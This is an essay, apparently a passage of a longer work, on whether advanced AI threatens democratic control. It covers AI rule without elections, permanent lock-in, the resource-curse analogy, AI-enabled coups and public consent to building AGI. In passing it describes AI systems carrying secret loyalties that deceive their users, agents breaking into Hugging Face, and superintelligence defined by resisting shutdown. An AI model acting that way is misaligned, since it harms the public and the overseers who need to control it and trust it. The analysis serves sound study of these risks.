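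In the second case, a wise AI governs without elections, and nobody can dismiss it. It would win an election by a wide margin every year, and it makes exactly the decisions that a popular elected government would make. The public's inability to remove it would become apparent only if people changed their minds, and by then it would be too late to gain that power. Public approval would also be poor evidence of consent if the AI ran the schools and the news.

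Sparrow would not accept an AI's promise to resign when asked, even a sincere one, because the AI could still choose to break it, and the ultimate check on any government is that its citizens can overthrow it. He thinks humans would stay free only if the AI could not act against their interests, and he doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence. Fixing its motives in place would also be dangerous, because its idea of human interests might diverge from what humans came to want.

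Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's argument proves too much. A perfectly good god would also dominate people, since they could neither contest its decisions nor overthrow it, yet many people hope that such a god exists. Luck then imagines a humanity that grows decadent with the help of a friendly AI and decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxury. An AI that could never act against human interests would not stop them, but one that could would. The second future is better, so Luck concludes that people should want as much freedom as is compatible with somebody intervening for the right reasons. He compares this power to intervene with that of parents over children, though he doesn't claim that adults are like children, and he is not confident that a real superintelligence would be a suitable guardian. He also quotes Pettit wondering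 whether only "god-like" or "machine-like" creatures could sustain a republic.

Luck's story shows that other things can outweigh self-government in an emergency, but it shows much less about permanent rule. An AI that prevented genocide and left every other decision to voters would be closer to a constitutional court than to a dictator, and humanity would keep most of its democracy. The AI in the hard case, however, decides everything. Justifying that would require showing that people left to themselves would make terrible decisions almost all the time.

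In the third case, the world's people vote to give a ruler all power forever, after years of honest debate, with a free press and a secret ballot. Some results of this kind fit Ord's category of "desired" dystopia, which most of the people living in it want. An outcome can therefore be an existential catastrophe even if it has popular support.

A democratic vote to install a permanent ruler creates an undemocratic government, because democratic control includes the ability to reverse a decision later. Those who voted against the ruler lose that ability, as do those who voted in favour and regret it, and everyone born afterwards never has it. Ord's *The Precipice* describes this danger well in its opening pages, which warn that humanity lacks the maturity and foresight to avoid mistakes from which it could never recover.

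A vote to give up all power takes every later decision away from the next generation. Every generation binds the next in some ways, such as by draining a wetland or burying nuclear waste, but the next generation can still decide what to do about the waste.

A constitution could forbid voters to abolish democracy, but the ban would be secure only if voters could never repeal it. This permanent limit seems justified, because it keeps open far more choices than it closes. But a defender of the constitutive reading then has to admit that some permanent limits on what voters can do are not catastrophes, and may be what preserves democracy.

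### What would make the loss permanent

Most people in history lived without democracy, but humanity did not lose its potential, because later generations could change how they were governed. Losing democracy would therefore be an existential catastrophe in itself only if something made the loss irreversible.

The claim that a loss of democracy is permanent needs its own evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a society's failure to recover by some date doesn't prove that it never will, and that a low estimated chance of recovery is not the same as irreversibility. They count the permanent loss of human influence over the future as an existential outcome, even if people remain numerous and prosperous, but they leave open how that influence has to be distributed among people. Permanent rule by an AI would qualify, but permanent rule by five people might not, because some humans would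 still influence the future.

In a 2005 Econlib preview of his chapter, Caplan noted that Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich lasted less than thirteen years, that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping allowed the Chinese to resume fairly normal lives after Mao. He asked whether such regimes are bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky. He thought that if their rulers could learn from history how to make them last, totalitarianism would be among the most important catastrophic risks to prevent.

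According to 80,000 Hours, totalitarian states have typically fallen because of war, resistance or failed succession. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the EA Forum, adds drift in a regime's values. A permanent regime would have to survive all of these.

Caplan thought succession was the hardest problem for a totalitarian state, and linked it to the existence of other countries. A totalitarian state has to learn from freer rivals or fall dangerously far behind them, so its future leaders encounter foreign ideas, lose faith in the system, and loosen it when they take power. A world government would have no such rivals, and an AI that permanently enforced its owners' wishes might remove the remaining obstacle by solving the succession problem.

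Every dictatorship so far has had neighbours that could invade it, shelter its exiles or become richer than it, so the fact that they all fell or changed is weak evidence about a regime with no neighbours. Biology might eventually weaken such a regime if its rulers grow old and leave power to their children, since children differ from their parents, and over thousands of generations evolution could change the temperament of the whole species. Rulers who cured ageing, or an AI with stable aims, could avoid this.

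The longer humanity could last, the smaller the chance of escape per century must be for a tyranny to count as an existential catastrophe. Suppose a world tyranny has a 1 per cent chance of falling in each century. It would last ten thousand years on average, longer than recorded history, and would be worse than anything that has happened so far. Yet the chance that it would still be standing after a hundred thousand years is less than one in twenty thousand. If humanity could otherwise flourish for a billion years, nearly all of its potential would survive the tyranny, provided the tyrants didn't cause some other permanent loss first. By contrast, a regime with only a 1 per cent chance of ever falling would leave humanity with almost no hope of fulfilling its potential. "Nearly permanent" could describe either regime, so people who use the phrase should say which they mean.

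Permanence is not always bad. Bostrom calls a world order a singleton if it has a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can control its domain effectively and permanently prevent any threat to its supremacy. A singleton could be a tyranny, but it could also be a democracy, a dominant AI, or a set of global norms strong enough to enforce themselves. Because it has no rivals, it can solve problems that separate states cannot, such as an arms race. It might also do no more than enforce a few treaty rules. Its stability is terrible only if the wrong kind of singleton takes power, since nobody could then undo the mistake. The permanence of a democratic singleton would be harmless because voters could still change anything it did.

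A democratic world government might not stay democratic. *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, warns that a world government would leave people nowhere to emigrate to and might end in global despotism, though it ranks despotism as the least likely of the dangers it discusses. Caplan feared that exaggerated worries about doomsday would become the excuse for uniting the world. A reader of his 2005 post replied that dictators usually justify emergency powers by pointing to a foreign enemy, and a world government would have none. That is true, but it could still invoke terrorists or rebels, and if it did become a tyranny, nobody outside could help. An unelected singleton would be more worrying because it would have no democracy to lose, but putting all the world's power in one place is risky even with elections.

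### Separating extinction from the ethics of societies

*Democratising Risk*, by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, proposes separating disputes like these from the rest of the field. There would be three subjects: the study of what could cause a global catastrophe or human extinction, the ethics of extinction, and "existential ethics", the study of how different forms of society compare and which futures are better.

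They argue that existing definitions of existential risk conflate these subjects. Almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, but people disagree deeply about which societies are worth protecting. Nobody can identify a dystopia without first deciding what is morally valuable, so Ord's plan to remove existential risks first and discuss humanity's potential afterwards can't work as stated. This confusion has also led journalists to repeatedly report Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe as his estimate of the chance of extinction.

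On this scheme, whether permanent loss of democracy is itself an existential catastrophe is a question for existential ethics, while whether control affects the chance of extinction is a question about causes. An analyst would therefore report the two risks separately in the earlier example with few controllers, giving a 9.5 per cent chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI and a 22.8 per cent chance of permanent undemocratic rule, and let readers decide whether to add them.

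But someone eventually has to compare the two risks. A plan to move all advanced AI into one guarded government laboratory might, for example, cut the probability of extinction by three percentage points and raise the probability of permanently losing democracy by ten. Caplan's remark about eternal totalitarianism suggests rejecting the plan. Someone who thinks life under most dictators is tolerable and extinction is the end of everything might reasonably accept it. Cremer and Kemp concede that the subjects overlap here, because judging whether a safety measure is proportionate requires some debate about what kind of society is worth having.

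They also suggest that it may be easier to start by listing the dystopias that most theories of value condemn than to agree on what humanity's potential is. The list would surely include a permanent, worldwide version of Stalin's Soviet Union. It probably would not include permanent rule by five kind owners, unless there were good reason to think they would stop being kind.

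## How AI that obeys its owners could end democratic control

Rulers who need their people have a reason to treat them decently, even if they aren't kind. A king who taxes farms has a reason to keep the farmers alive, and a factory owner whose workers can strike has a reason to listen to them. If an obedient AI did this work, its owners might have neither reason. On this argument, advanced AI could end democratic control even if it works exactly as its owners want.

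Carvalho worries about who controls the people in control of AI. He describes three processes that could greatly enlarge AI's political effects: economic concentration, the end of mutual dependence between elites and everyone else, and a collapse in human productivity. He describes the chain of causes in words, without a mathematical model, and calls the exercise speculative.

### An economy inside a few companies

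Carvalho begins with two pressures on Western governments, rivalry with China and the need for economic growth to pay for promises already made. The US Treasury puts the country's unfunded obligations at $79.5 trillion over 75 years, nearly all of it for Social Security and Medicare. Carvalho expects that politicians who are afraid to cut these programmes will look to AI for the money, and so will exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, then help finance them, shield them from competitors and guard their secrets. As an early sign, Carvalho cites Stargate, a $500 billion joint venture to build AI infrastructure, which its backers announced at the White House in January 2025.

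With cheap capital and lighter regulation, the favoured companies can buy up their suppliers and customers. They can also take other firms' profits without buying the firms. If an accountancy firm dismisses its staff and rebuilds its work around one company's AI, that company can raise its price until most of the firm's profit is gone, because the firm has no accountants left to fall back on. Economists call this the hold-up problem. This works only if there are few leading AI companies, or if they act together, since otherwise the firm would switch to another supplier.

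Wealth on this scale buys political influence through donations and the media, and Carvalho describes less familiar ways AI companies could gain it. If unemployment destroys income tax revenue, the government has to raise money from the companies, which can then bargain over what it spends. The companies could also cut off a critic's access to AI, or quietly give her a worse version, which would be hard to prove. They could even do this to a whole country from abroad, with an effect like that of a general strike.

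Each step is plausible, but there are many of them, and the government does surprisingly little in this story. A state that finances, protects and guards a company has a good deal of power over it. Carvalho himself notes that governments took control of factories during major wars. If they did the same with AI, control would pass from five owners to a few ministers, which might be better for democracy or might just put a different small group in charge.

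### What rulers need people for

The argument from dependence, which doesn't require a monopoly, is that rulers grant rights and share wealth when refusing would leave them worse off. Refusing can hurt rulers because they need people to pay taxes, work and fight, and people can stop. AI could remove each need. Companies that run on AI would pay the taxes, AI systems and robots would do the work, and machines would handle the fighting and policing.

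A simple inequality makes the logic clearer. Rulers concede when

C < S + pL

Suppose rulers lose C if they grant a concession. If they refuse, they lose S through strikes and other non-cooperation, and there is a probability p of a successful revolt, in which they would lose a further L. Their expected loss from refusing is therefore S + pL, and they concede when this is greater than C. Take the invented numbers C = 20, S = 15, p = 0.2 and L = 100. The expected loss from refusing is 35, so the rulers concede. If they automate the workforce, S drops to zero and the expected loss falls to 20, which leaves them indifferent. If surveillance and robot police then cut p to 0.02, the expected loss falls to 2, and the rulers refuse.

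This is a crude version of Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, which Garfinkel used to explain the rise of democracy and Carvalho also relies on. For the effect of AI on p, Carvalho cites research on China by Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition technology, and that these purchases reduce unrest. This is evidence that AI can make protest less effective, though it comes from a state that was already authoritarian.

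AI would also change C, but how much depends on what people are asking for. If AI made the rulers a hundred times richer, they could feed and house everyone for a trivial share of their wealth, and mild affection or a faint fear of trouble might be enough to persuade them. Sharing power would still put all their wealth at risk, because voters with real power could take it. The dependence argument therefore gives more reason to expect the loss of democracy than to expect poverty, although its proponents usually predict both.

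Carvalho would not count on the owners' affection for other people. A feudal lord was hard on his peasants, but he knew his steward, butcher and blacksmith, and he depended on others to grow his food. Today a family that owns a car factory sells cars, employs people, and pays tax at every stage. With advanced AI, the family could convert the factory to make robots that cook, build, and farm its land. It would then hire nobody and buy almost nothing, leaving the state almost no transactions to tax. A determined government could still tax the land or the factory, but only if it had the power to collect, and the family could use its robots to resist.

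The collapse in human productivity would make all this happen sooner. Carvalho imagines a student deciding whether to learn to program. An AI that once beat half of all programmers now beats 85 per cent, as happened when Google DeepMind replaced AlphaCode with a second version in 2023. The student and many others decide not to learn. The next group of programmers is weaker, so the same AI beats 95 per cent of them without improving. Employers then automate more jobs, which discourages still more students. Skills also support one another, and people learn work habits from those around them, so the damage could spread to tasks that nobody has automated. AI might then reach the human level partly because people had become less skilled.

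This is the weakest of Carvalho's three processes. His closest precedent is the ruin of indigenous societies under colonial rule, but the colonisers took land and children by force, whereas here students would be choosing other courses. He also reports good evidence that AI currently makes people more productive in customer support, medical diagnosis and software. Go provides a counterexample. After a DeepMind program beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, players studied the machines' moves and changed how they played, and in 2023 a human beat a top program by exploiting its weaknesses. But people play Go because they enjoy it, and few people do accounts for that reason. A generation that never learned accounting would have little to bargain with if it later wanted its influence back.

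### The evidence from oil

"Rentier states" get much of their income from sources such as oil or minerals rather than from their citizens' work. They often do worse for ordinary people than countries with more varied economies, partly because a ruler who sells oil gains little from building schools. Economists call this the resource curse. In their 2025 essay series, *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine expect AI to have the same effect on any government or company that can replace its people. The series grew out of an earlier essay, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. Its author clarified that he was less worried about inequality between rich and poor than about society having less reason to care about people at all, while those already in power became harder to remove.

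Oil does not always have this effect. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor in the early 1970s, each spent decades under a single autocrat, and each received a little over $8,000 per person in resource income between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, a drop of 94 per cent. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, or 59 per cent, and a small circle around the president kept most of the money. Eibl and Hertog think Oman did better because its ruler was more afraid of being overthrown. In terms of the inequality, S was low in both countries, but pL was high in Oman.

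That supports the dependence argument, since Oman's rulers were generous when they had something to fear. But Omanis received hospitals without gaining the power to dismiss the sultan. A government can look after its people well without giving them any democratic control, so the survival of welfare payments in an automated economy would be little evidence that democracy had survived.

Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway, the famous example, had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil. Its oil fund is now worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each Norwegian.

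Where a government's money comes from is a much weaker sign of the intelligence curse than whether citizens can still remove the people who spend it. *The Intelligence Curse* suggests that people will know the curse is taking hold when governments get their revenue the way resource states do. But it puts the resource share of state revenue at about 30 per cent in Norway, a third in the Democratic Republic of Congo and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. Norway and the Congo are almost equal on this measure, yet Norway is among the best-governed countries in the world and the Congo is among the poorest.

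Political scientists also disagree about whether oil causes dictatorship. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods, instead of comparing countries with each other, and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals was not associated with more authoritarian government. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the harm began only after the 1970s, when governments in developing countries took control of oil income from foreign companies. If Andersen and Ross are right, the dispute does little to weaken the dependence argument, because oil can free a ruler from taxpayers only if the ruler gets the money.

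Oil is at best a partial test, though. Oil revenue replaces taxes, but an oil-rich dictator still needs people to run the ministries and guard the palace, and guards can change sides. Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse because it could replace those people too. AI also keeps improving and never runs out, so its owners, unlike Saudi Arabia's rulers today, would have no reason to develop another source of income.

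On the other hand, competition could prevent AI companies from living on easy profits. Oil stays in the ground while its owner does nothing, but an AI company that stops spending soon falls behind its competitors, who may also drive down the price of whatever it sells. Competition wouldn't necessarily help workers, because the money might go to whoever owned the land, energy and chips.

### Taking power without followers

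The dependence argument explains why rulers who already have power might refuse to share it. In a democracy, citizens already have power, so somebody would have to take it from them. If Norway's experience is a guide, good institutions can survive long after the government stops needing everyone's taxes.

A coup is the most direct way to take power, but it currently requires many people's cooperation. Soldiers have to obey the plotters, and officials have to carry out the new government's orders. Many coups fail because some of these people refuse. In their 2025 study *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could make their cooperation unnecessary, even in an established democracy.

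They identify three dangers. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him alone. The head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that other people, including armies, then buy and trust. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking and designing weapons. *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution with Davidson, puts the likelihood of an AI-enabled coup at about 10 per cent over the next 30 years. Nobody has a track record of forecasting such events, so this figure is better read as a sign of how seriously the researchers take the danger than as a measurement. None of the three dangers requires a fault in the AI, since even a system with a secret loyalty, which may be deceiving almost everyone,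 is doing what its maker intended.

The study proposes that AI companies set and enforce rules against such uses, check their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several parties. It also proposes that governments limit their own use of AI by law, watch the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical purposes from several independent suppliers, so that one corrupted system can't disable everything.

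An AI that followed a rule against helping with coups could not be perfectly obedient to its owners, because it would have to refuse some of their orders, as a soldier might refuse to fire on a crowd. But people who seize power usually claim that the law is on their side, so the AI would have to judge whether an emergency decree was genuine. The owners might also retrain it. The rule would protect the public only if someone outside the company could see what the owners had changed and stop them. Without that oversight, elections and courts might continue much as before but have less and less effect on what AI systems did.

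### Making the result last

*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how AI could solve succession, which Caplan thought was the hardest problem for a totalitarian state. Today, a founder's intentions survive in documents that later generations reinterpret or forget. An AI could store those intentions in detail as digital data, keep copies in many places, and compare them to correct errors. If the AI also ran the army and the economy, the regime would not need to persuade each new generation to cooperate.

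They conclude that it would be technically possible for institutions built on such AI to pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, assuming that somebody has solved alignment and that no outside power is strong enough to interfere. A Forethought post suggests how the second assumption might hold even across the galaxy. If a star system is much easier to defend than to attack, whoever first gets hold of one could keep it indefinitely. The post also estimates a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress speeds up very sharply, will start within ten years. Several new ways of making power permanent might then arrive in quick succession, leaving people little time to notice and correct mistakes.

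The same methods could preserve a constitution that guaranteed free elections, so it would matter a great deal who was in power when the methods became available.

### Voters who do not work

Pensioners are a problem for the dependence argument. Most do no paid work and few could fight in a war, yet politicians are afraid of them. Carvalho reports that poverty among old people in the United States fell from 30 to 13 per cent between 1967 and 2000, and cites research that attributes the whole fall to higher Social Security benefits. He also asks readers to imagine the political reaction to an attempt to abolish Social Security. But he lists pensions among the reforms that an elite with advanced AI might undo. If pensioners can defend their incomes without working, it isn't obvious why everybody else couldn't do the same.

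The usual reply is that pensioners are protected by other people who still work. Workers pay the taxes that fund pensions, and human officials send out the money. The police and soldiers who would enforce an elected government's decision have elderly parents and expect to retire themselves. A government that stopped paying pensions would anger people whose labour it needed. If AI did all the work, the government would no longer need these people.

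I find nothing in the reply that shows votes are powerless by themselves, and pensioners show that a legal right can outlast the bargaining power of the people who hold it. But pensioners are a minority in a society that still depends on human labour. No country has yet tried to sustain a democracy when almost nobody's work was needed. At most, the example of pensioners suggests that people's rights would last for some time after their work stopped being needed. Workers who expected to lose their jobs could use their votes beforehand to get something more solid than a promise, such as a public share in AI companies modelled on Norway's oil fund.

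### Rivals and open models

The argument looks less frightening if nobody can monopolise AI. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download and run the models. *AI Risk and the Resource Curse*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, accepts that AI could make many people economically unnecessary and recommends making the technology available to everyone.

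Carvalho takes this possibility seriously, because the Chinese company DeepSeek released two strong open models while he was writing. DeepSeek said it trained one of them for $5.58 million, probably less than a tenth of what its American rivals spent. The other, built for reasoning, came out in January 2025, only four months after OpenAI's closed reasoning model o1. If people everywhere could run advanced AI cheaply, the leading companies couldn't threaten to cut them off, and any country could have its own system.

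A four-month lag might matter a great deal to somebody planning a coup, who needs an advantage only once, even though it hardly matters in the market for accounting software. People who get a model's weights for free may also still have to pay for the chips to run it. Carvalho says that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes 92 per cent of the world's most advanced processors, so a household might be able to run one copy of a model while the five owners ran ten million. Profits could also shift to companies that build services on top of the models, much as Google and Amazon made more from the internet than the firms that supplied its equipment. A government worried about weapons might ban open models.

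Even if none of this happens and every citizen has an AI as good as the owners', citizens will still have no labour that anyone needs. Carvalho therefore thinks that the end of mutual dependence is a danger even without monopoly, and that the winners would be those who already had money and connections. But if citizens also owned the chips and robots that their AI ran on, they would have something that could be taxed and that they could withhold. Open models are much more promising as part of this larger change in ownership than as free downloads alone.

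Rivalry among the powerful might also protect democracy. Some economists argue that the vote spread because competing elites used elections to share power or to win allies against each other. Carvalho worries that AI would give the elite a common interest and make such arrangements unnecessary, though he also thinks that citizens may have to rely on the support of a sympathetic faction. If the five owners fell out, two of them might offer the public a vote in return for its help. They would have a reason to do so only if the public's help were worth having, so this protection also requires the powerful to depend on the public.

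Carvalho's remedies mostly aim to spread power. Competition authorities look mainly at market shares. One common index adds up the squares of firms' percentage shares, so a market of four equal firms scores 2,500, rising to 3,750 if two of them merge. This method misses control that stretches across many industries. For example, an investor could buy 51 per cent of a company worth $100 billion. That company could buy 51 per cent of ten companies worth $10 billion each, and each of those could buy 51 per cent of ten more worth $1 billion each. The investor would then control firms with a combined value of $300 billion, although her own share would be worth only about $90 billion. Carvalho wants regulators to trace such networks when they judge a merger, and to treat the concentration of power as a danger in itself.

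He also wants democracies other than the United States to develop their own AI, as Britain and France developed their own nuclear weapons. This would do little to stop a government from ignoring its own citizens, but it would help ensure that a country that lost its democracy still had free neighbours. Regimes with free neighbours have been harder to make permanent.

His third proposal is to choose some members of the legislature by lot, as ancient Athens chose many of its officials. Randomly chosen legislators would know less than professional politicians, but Carvalho thinks AI could supply the expertise, and that it will matter more for legislators to share ordinary citizens' interests. This is a good idea for a country whose laws still bind the powerful. It would not help much once someone else controlled the machines that enforced the laws, so it would have to come early, as Norway's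 institutions did.

None of these measures makes people necessary again. *The Intelligence Curse* proposes to do that by developing technology that keeps humans relevant, and Carvalho agrees that AI should add to human abilities where it can. But employers with AI that helps workers will usually be glad to have AI that doesn't need workers, and competitors will push them to buy it. Carvalho quotes the historian Karl Polanyi's view that a community should slow a change that is happening too fast, but says that slowing AI would be unwise and nearly impossible. If he is wrong, delay would be the only remedy that let people keep the bargaining power they already have.

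If the five owners had an oil field instead of an AI, they would be rich and perhaps cruel, but they would still need drillers, clerks and guards, any of whom might turn against them. If Norway had the AI instead, its voters could decide to live on the proceeds, with a fair chance of keeping the government that paid them. So it matters who is in control. But the five owners are so much more dangerous than any previous oligarchs because the technology itself can replace the people whose cooperation every earlier ruler needed.

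## Who decides whether to build advanced AI, and who should

If an obedient AI would free its owners from needing anyone else, the public has the most influence over them before they build it. A handful of companies now decide whether to build it, and American law does not require them to get anyone's permission. The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, argue in *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (2024) that this is undemocratic however well the companies behave.

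### A choice that belongs to the public

Lazar and Pascal define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a computer system that performs any human cognitive function at least as well as the median person. They argue that building AGI is a choice, because its arrival is not inevitable, and that this choice would profoundly affect everyone, because AGI could disrupt economies, politics and culture more than any earlier invention. In a democracy the people are sovereign, so they should make such a choice as equals, at least through their representatives. Lazar and Pascal conclude that safety rules, or "guardrails", are necessary but not nearly enough, and that the public should first decide whether it wants AGI at all.

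Their evidence for the first premise is human cloning, which governments managed to stop. The comparison favours their case a little, because few people wanted a cloned baby and no army needed one, whereas companies and governments expect enormous gains from AI. The physical infrastructure that AI requires may be better evidence. An opinion piece on Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, points out that the most powerful models need huge clusters of chips from a very concentrated supply chain, and that data centres need permits, land, water and grid connections. A government that wanted to stop a training run could therefore locate it, although a rival country might continue its own.

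The third premise is too broad. Nobody voted on whether to invent the printing press, the contraceptive pill or the internet, and a rule that the public must approve every transformative invention in advance would have let a nervous majority stop all of them. But Lazar and Pascal have a reason to treat AGI differently. Governing consists of cognitive tasks, such as designing and enforcing rules. If AGI did these better than people, schools, workplaces and government agencies would have a strong incentive to hand them to it. People might next let it choose which tasks to pursue, and later let it set society's priorities. As new threats arrived faster than anyone could deal with them, AGI might, without ever rebelling, end up with blanket authority to act on everyone's behalf.

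Lazar and Pascal do not expect human supervisors to prevent this. They write that decades of experience with automation show that people who only monitor an automated task perform badly when they suddenly have to step in. Supervisors might therefore not use the off switch, even if it worked perfectly.

This suggests a narrower premise, that the public should approve in advance any choice it could not undo later. Ovadya and colleagues propose a similar test. They argue that the moral case for deciding something democratically is stronger when the decision burdens or benefits other people, when those people cannot easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the trouble of consulting them. Superhuman AI meets all three conditions, while the pill does poorly on the second because a woman who doesn't want it doesn't have to take it.

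It is less clear when the vote should take place. Companies improve their systems a step at a time, and nobody can be sure beforehand which step will produce AGI. Voting early would mean deciding about something vague, but waiting might leave the decision too late. Lawmakers have tried to write definitions. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar defines superintelligence partly by the ability to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without authorisation, and keep running when a human tries to shut it down. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 seem to have had the second ability already.

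Requiring companies to get permission before they build advanced AI would protect the public much better than a power to stop them. A defender of the companies could say that the public has already decided, because elected governments know what the companies are doing and have let them continue, and a legislature that objects can pass a law. Lazar and Pascal describe this as a choice that people are making passively, by default. Allowing companies to proceed by default does little harm with most products, because a slow legislature can still ban the product later. But advanced AI might be impossible to take back, so when legislators are slow, divided or distracted, as they are most of the time, a ban may come too late.

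### Inputs, control and a public option

Lazar and Pascal give several AI companies credit for asking the public for its views, but they distinguish democratic inputs from democratic control. A company that only accepts inputs still sets the agenda, and it will probably not ask about the many decisions on which the public's interests conflict with its investors', such as where to get training data and how to filter it. Lazar and Pascal write that once investors have put tens of billions of dollars into a company, that money will determine the agenda, whatever the company's formal structure.

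In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board, whose stated duty was to humanity, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the largest investor. Within a week Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone. This shows that a board may be unable to use its formal powers. It is weaker evidence about investors' power, because employees influenced the result as much as investors did, and many of them seem to have wanted Altman back.

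If the public did decide in favour of AGI, Lazar and Pascal think the only reliably democratic way to get it would involve close democratic oversight and a "public option", a capable AI project that serves only the public interest and works alongside private research. They leave open who would own it. The closest thing in the United States was the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power, and they thought it would need about ten times the commitment.

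A public project would give the state its own experts and an alternative if a private supplier threatened to withdraw. But it would not let the public decide whether AGI is built, because private companies could carry on regardless, and it might just add another competitor. Nor does public money guarantee democratic control, since the minister who kept her AI programme secret was running a public project.

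The Oxford economist Maximilian Kasy calls for "public control of AI objectives through democratic means", which could operate in a single workplace, a country or the whole world. Literary Hub's *The story of humans versus machines*, an extract from his 2025 book *The Means of Prediction*, describes AI as automated decision-making that maximizes a measurable objective, such as the number of clicks on an advertisement. In a capitalist society, the people who choose the objective are usually the owners of the data, computers, expertise and energy, which Kasy calls "the means of prediction". He therefore argues that the real conflict is among members of society rather than between humans and machines. In his view, when AI harms people, the algorithm has usually achieved its objective, which was good for its owners and bad for everyone else.

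Kasy is right about much of the AI that people use today. If a social media feed makes its users miserable while it sells advertisements, better engineering will probably make things worse, and a vote by the users might help. But his account fits the decision to build AGI less well, because somebody has usually made that decision before anyone chooses the system's objective. Kasy also assumes that an AI will pursue the objective its makers give it, which people who worry about misalignment doubt.

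### Risks that nobody accepted

If a company's training run had a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone, to use an invented figure, the expected toll would be eight million deaths out of about eight billion people. The company's staff and investors have accepted the danger in return for pay or profit, but nobody else has. A surgeon who is sure that an operation will help still needs the patient's consent. On this argument, a company also needs the consent of the people it endangers, even if the risk is worth taking.

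Common Dreams makes a version of this argument, objecting that companies are building systems that could reorganise work, information and political power without the consent of the people affected. It says a company should have to show that it could control a system more capable than humanity before trying to build one. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Andy Masley mostly criticises people who call AI undemocratic, but he shares the worry about existential risks that "citizens never signed up for".

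A requirement of consent, taken literally, would forbid nearly everything. Every driver puts pedestrians in slight danger without asking them, and if each pedestrian had a veto, nobody could drive. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed a weaker condition, that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if the exposure belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Traffic arguably meets this condition, since most pedestrians also travel in cars and all of them may need an ambulance.

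It is not obvious that AI development shares risks and benefits fairly. A farmer in Malawi runs the same risk of extinction as an AI company's founder, but she imposes no comparable risk on the founder and has no claim on the profits. She might benefit from new medicines, but at present the company decides for her whether they are worth the risk. If asking each person for consent is impossible, the next best option is for the people at risk to decide together by a fair procedure. This kind of authorisation is weaker than consent because the people who lose the vote still run the risk.

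Refusing to build advanced AI also harms people without their consent, such as those with an illness that only advanced AI would cure. Their complaint may be weaker than that of the people whom building it would endanger, since most people think it worse to put others in danger than to fail to rescue them, but a decent procedure would have to take both into account. The argument from consent therefore supports letting the public decide, though it does not show that the public should decide against building.

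### Who counts as the public

Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population, so if they approved superhuman AI in a referendum, about 96 per cent of the people at risk would have had no vote.

The obvious remedy is the all-affected principle, which gives a say in a decision to everyone whose interests it affects. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin found the principle circular, because whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, and that depends on who has a vote. He thought the solution was to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which would mean giving nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything.

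Giving everyone in the world a vote would be absurd for a town's parking rules, but much less so for superhuman AI, because extinction would kill farmers in Malawi as surely as voters in California. But no institution could hold such a vote, and about half the world's governments would not allow an honest one. Goodin also considered a fallback, which is to let each group decide only matters that affect its own members alone. Under this rule, a country could decide on its own not to build superhuman AI, since that would endanger nobody abroad unless a more reckless country took its place, but it could not decide on its own to build it. A national vote against building would therefore have more authority than a vote in favor.

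Future people are harder to include. They cannot vote, though they may vastly outnumber everyone alive. If AI killed everyone, they would never be born, and philosophers disagree about whether that would wrong them. Wales has a commissioner who speaks for future generations, but she can only advise public bodies. It isn't clear how such a guardian should vote on AI, since later generations could gain or lose more from it than anyone now alive. The guardian could be more confident that they would want to be able to change the decision, which is a reason to prefer delay to an irreversible step.

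### A product that a quarter of people like

Masley thinks some talk of democratic AI threatens democracy. He distinguishes pluralist democracy, in which people with very different values control their government without forcing one way of life on everybody, from homogenising democracy, in which the majority treats its values as the true ones and makes everyone else go along with them. He imagines a town that is 80 per cent Catholic and 10 per cent Muslim, where residents vote on everything anyone builds. The Muslims want to buy land for a mosque, and they will probably lose the vote. If they do, the town will have treated them badly even though it followed a democratic procedure.

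He also thinks that a product should plainly exist if a quarter of people like it, half hate it, and the rest don't mind it. He thinks chatbots are roughly in this position, since about a quarter of Americans say they use one every day. In his view, people who claim that nobody is asking for data centres are pushing those users out of the debate.

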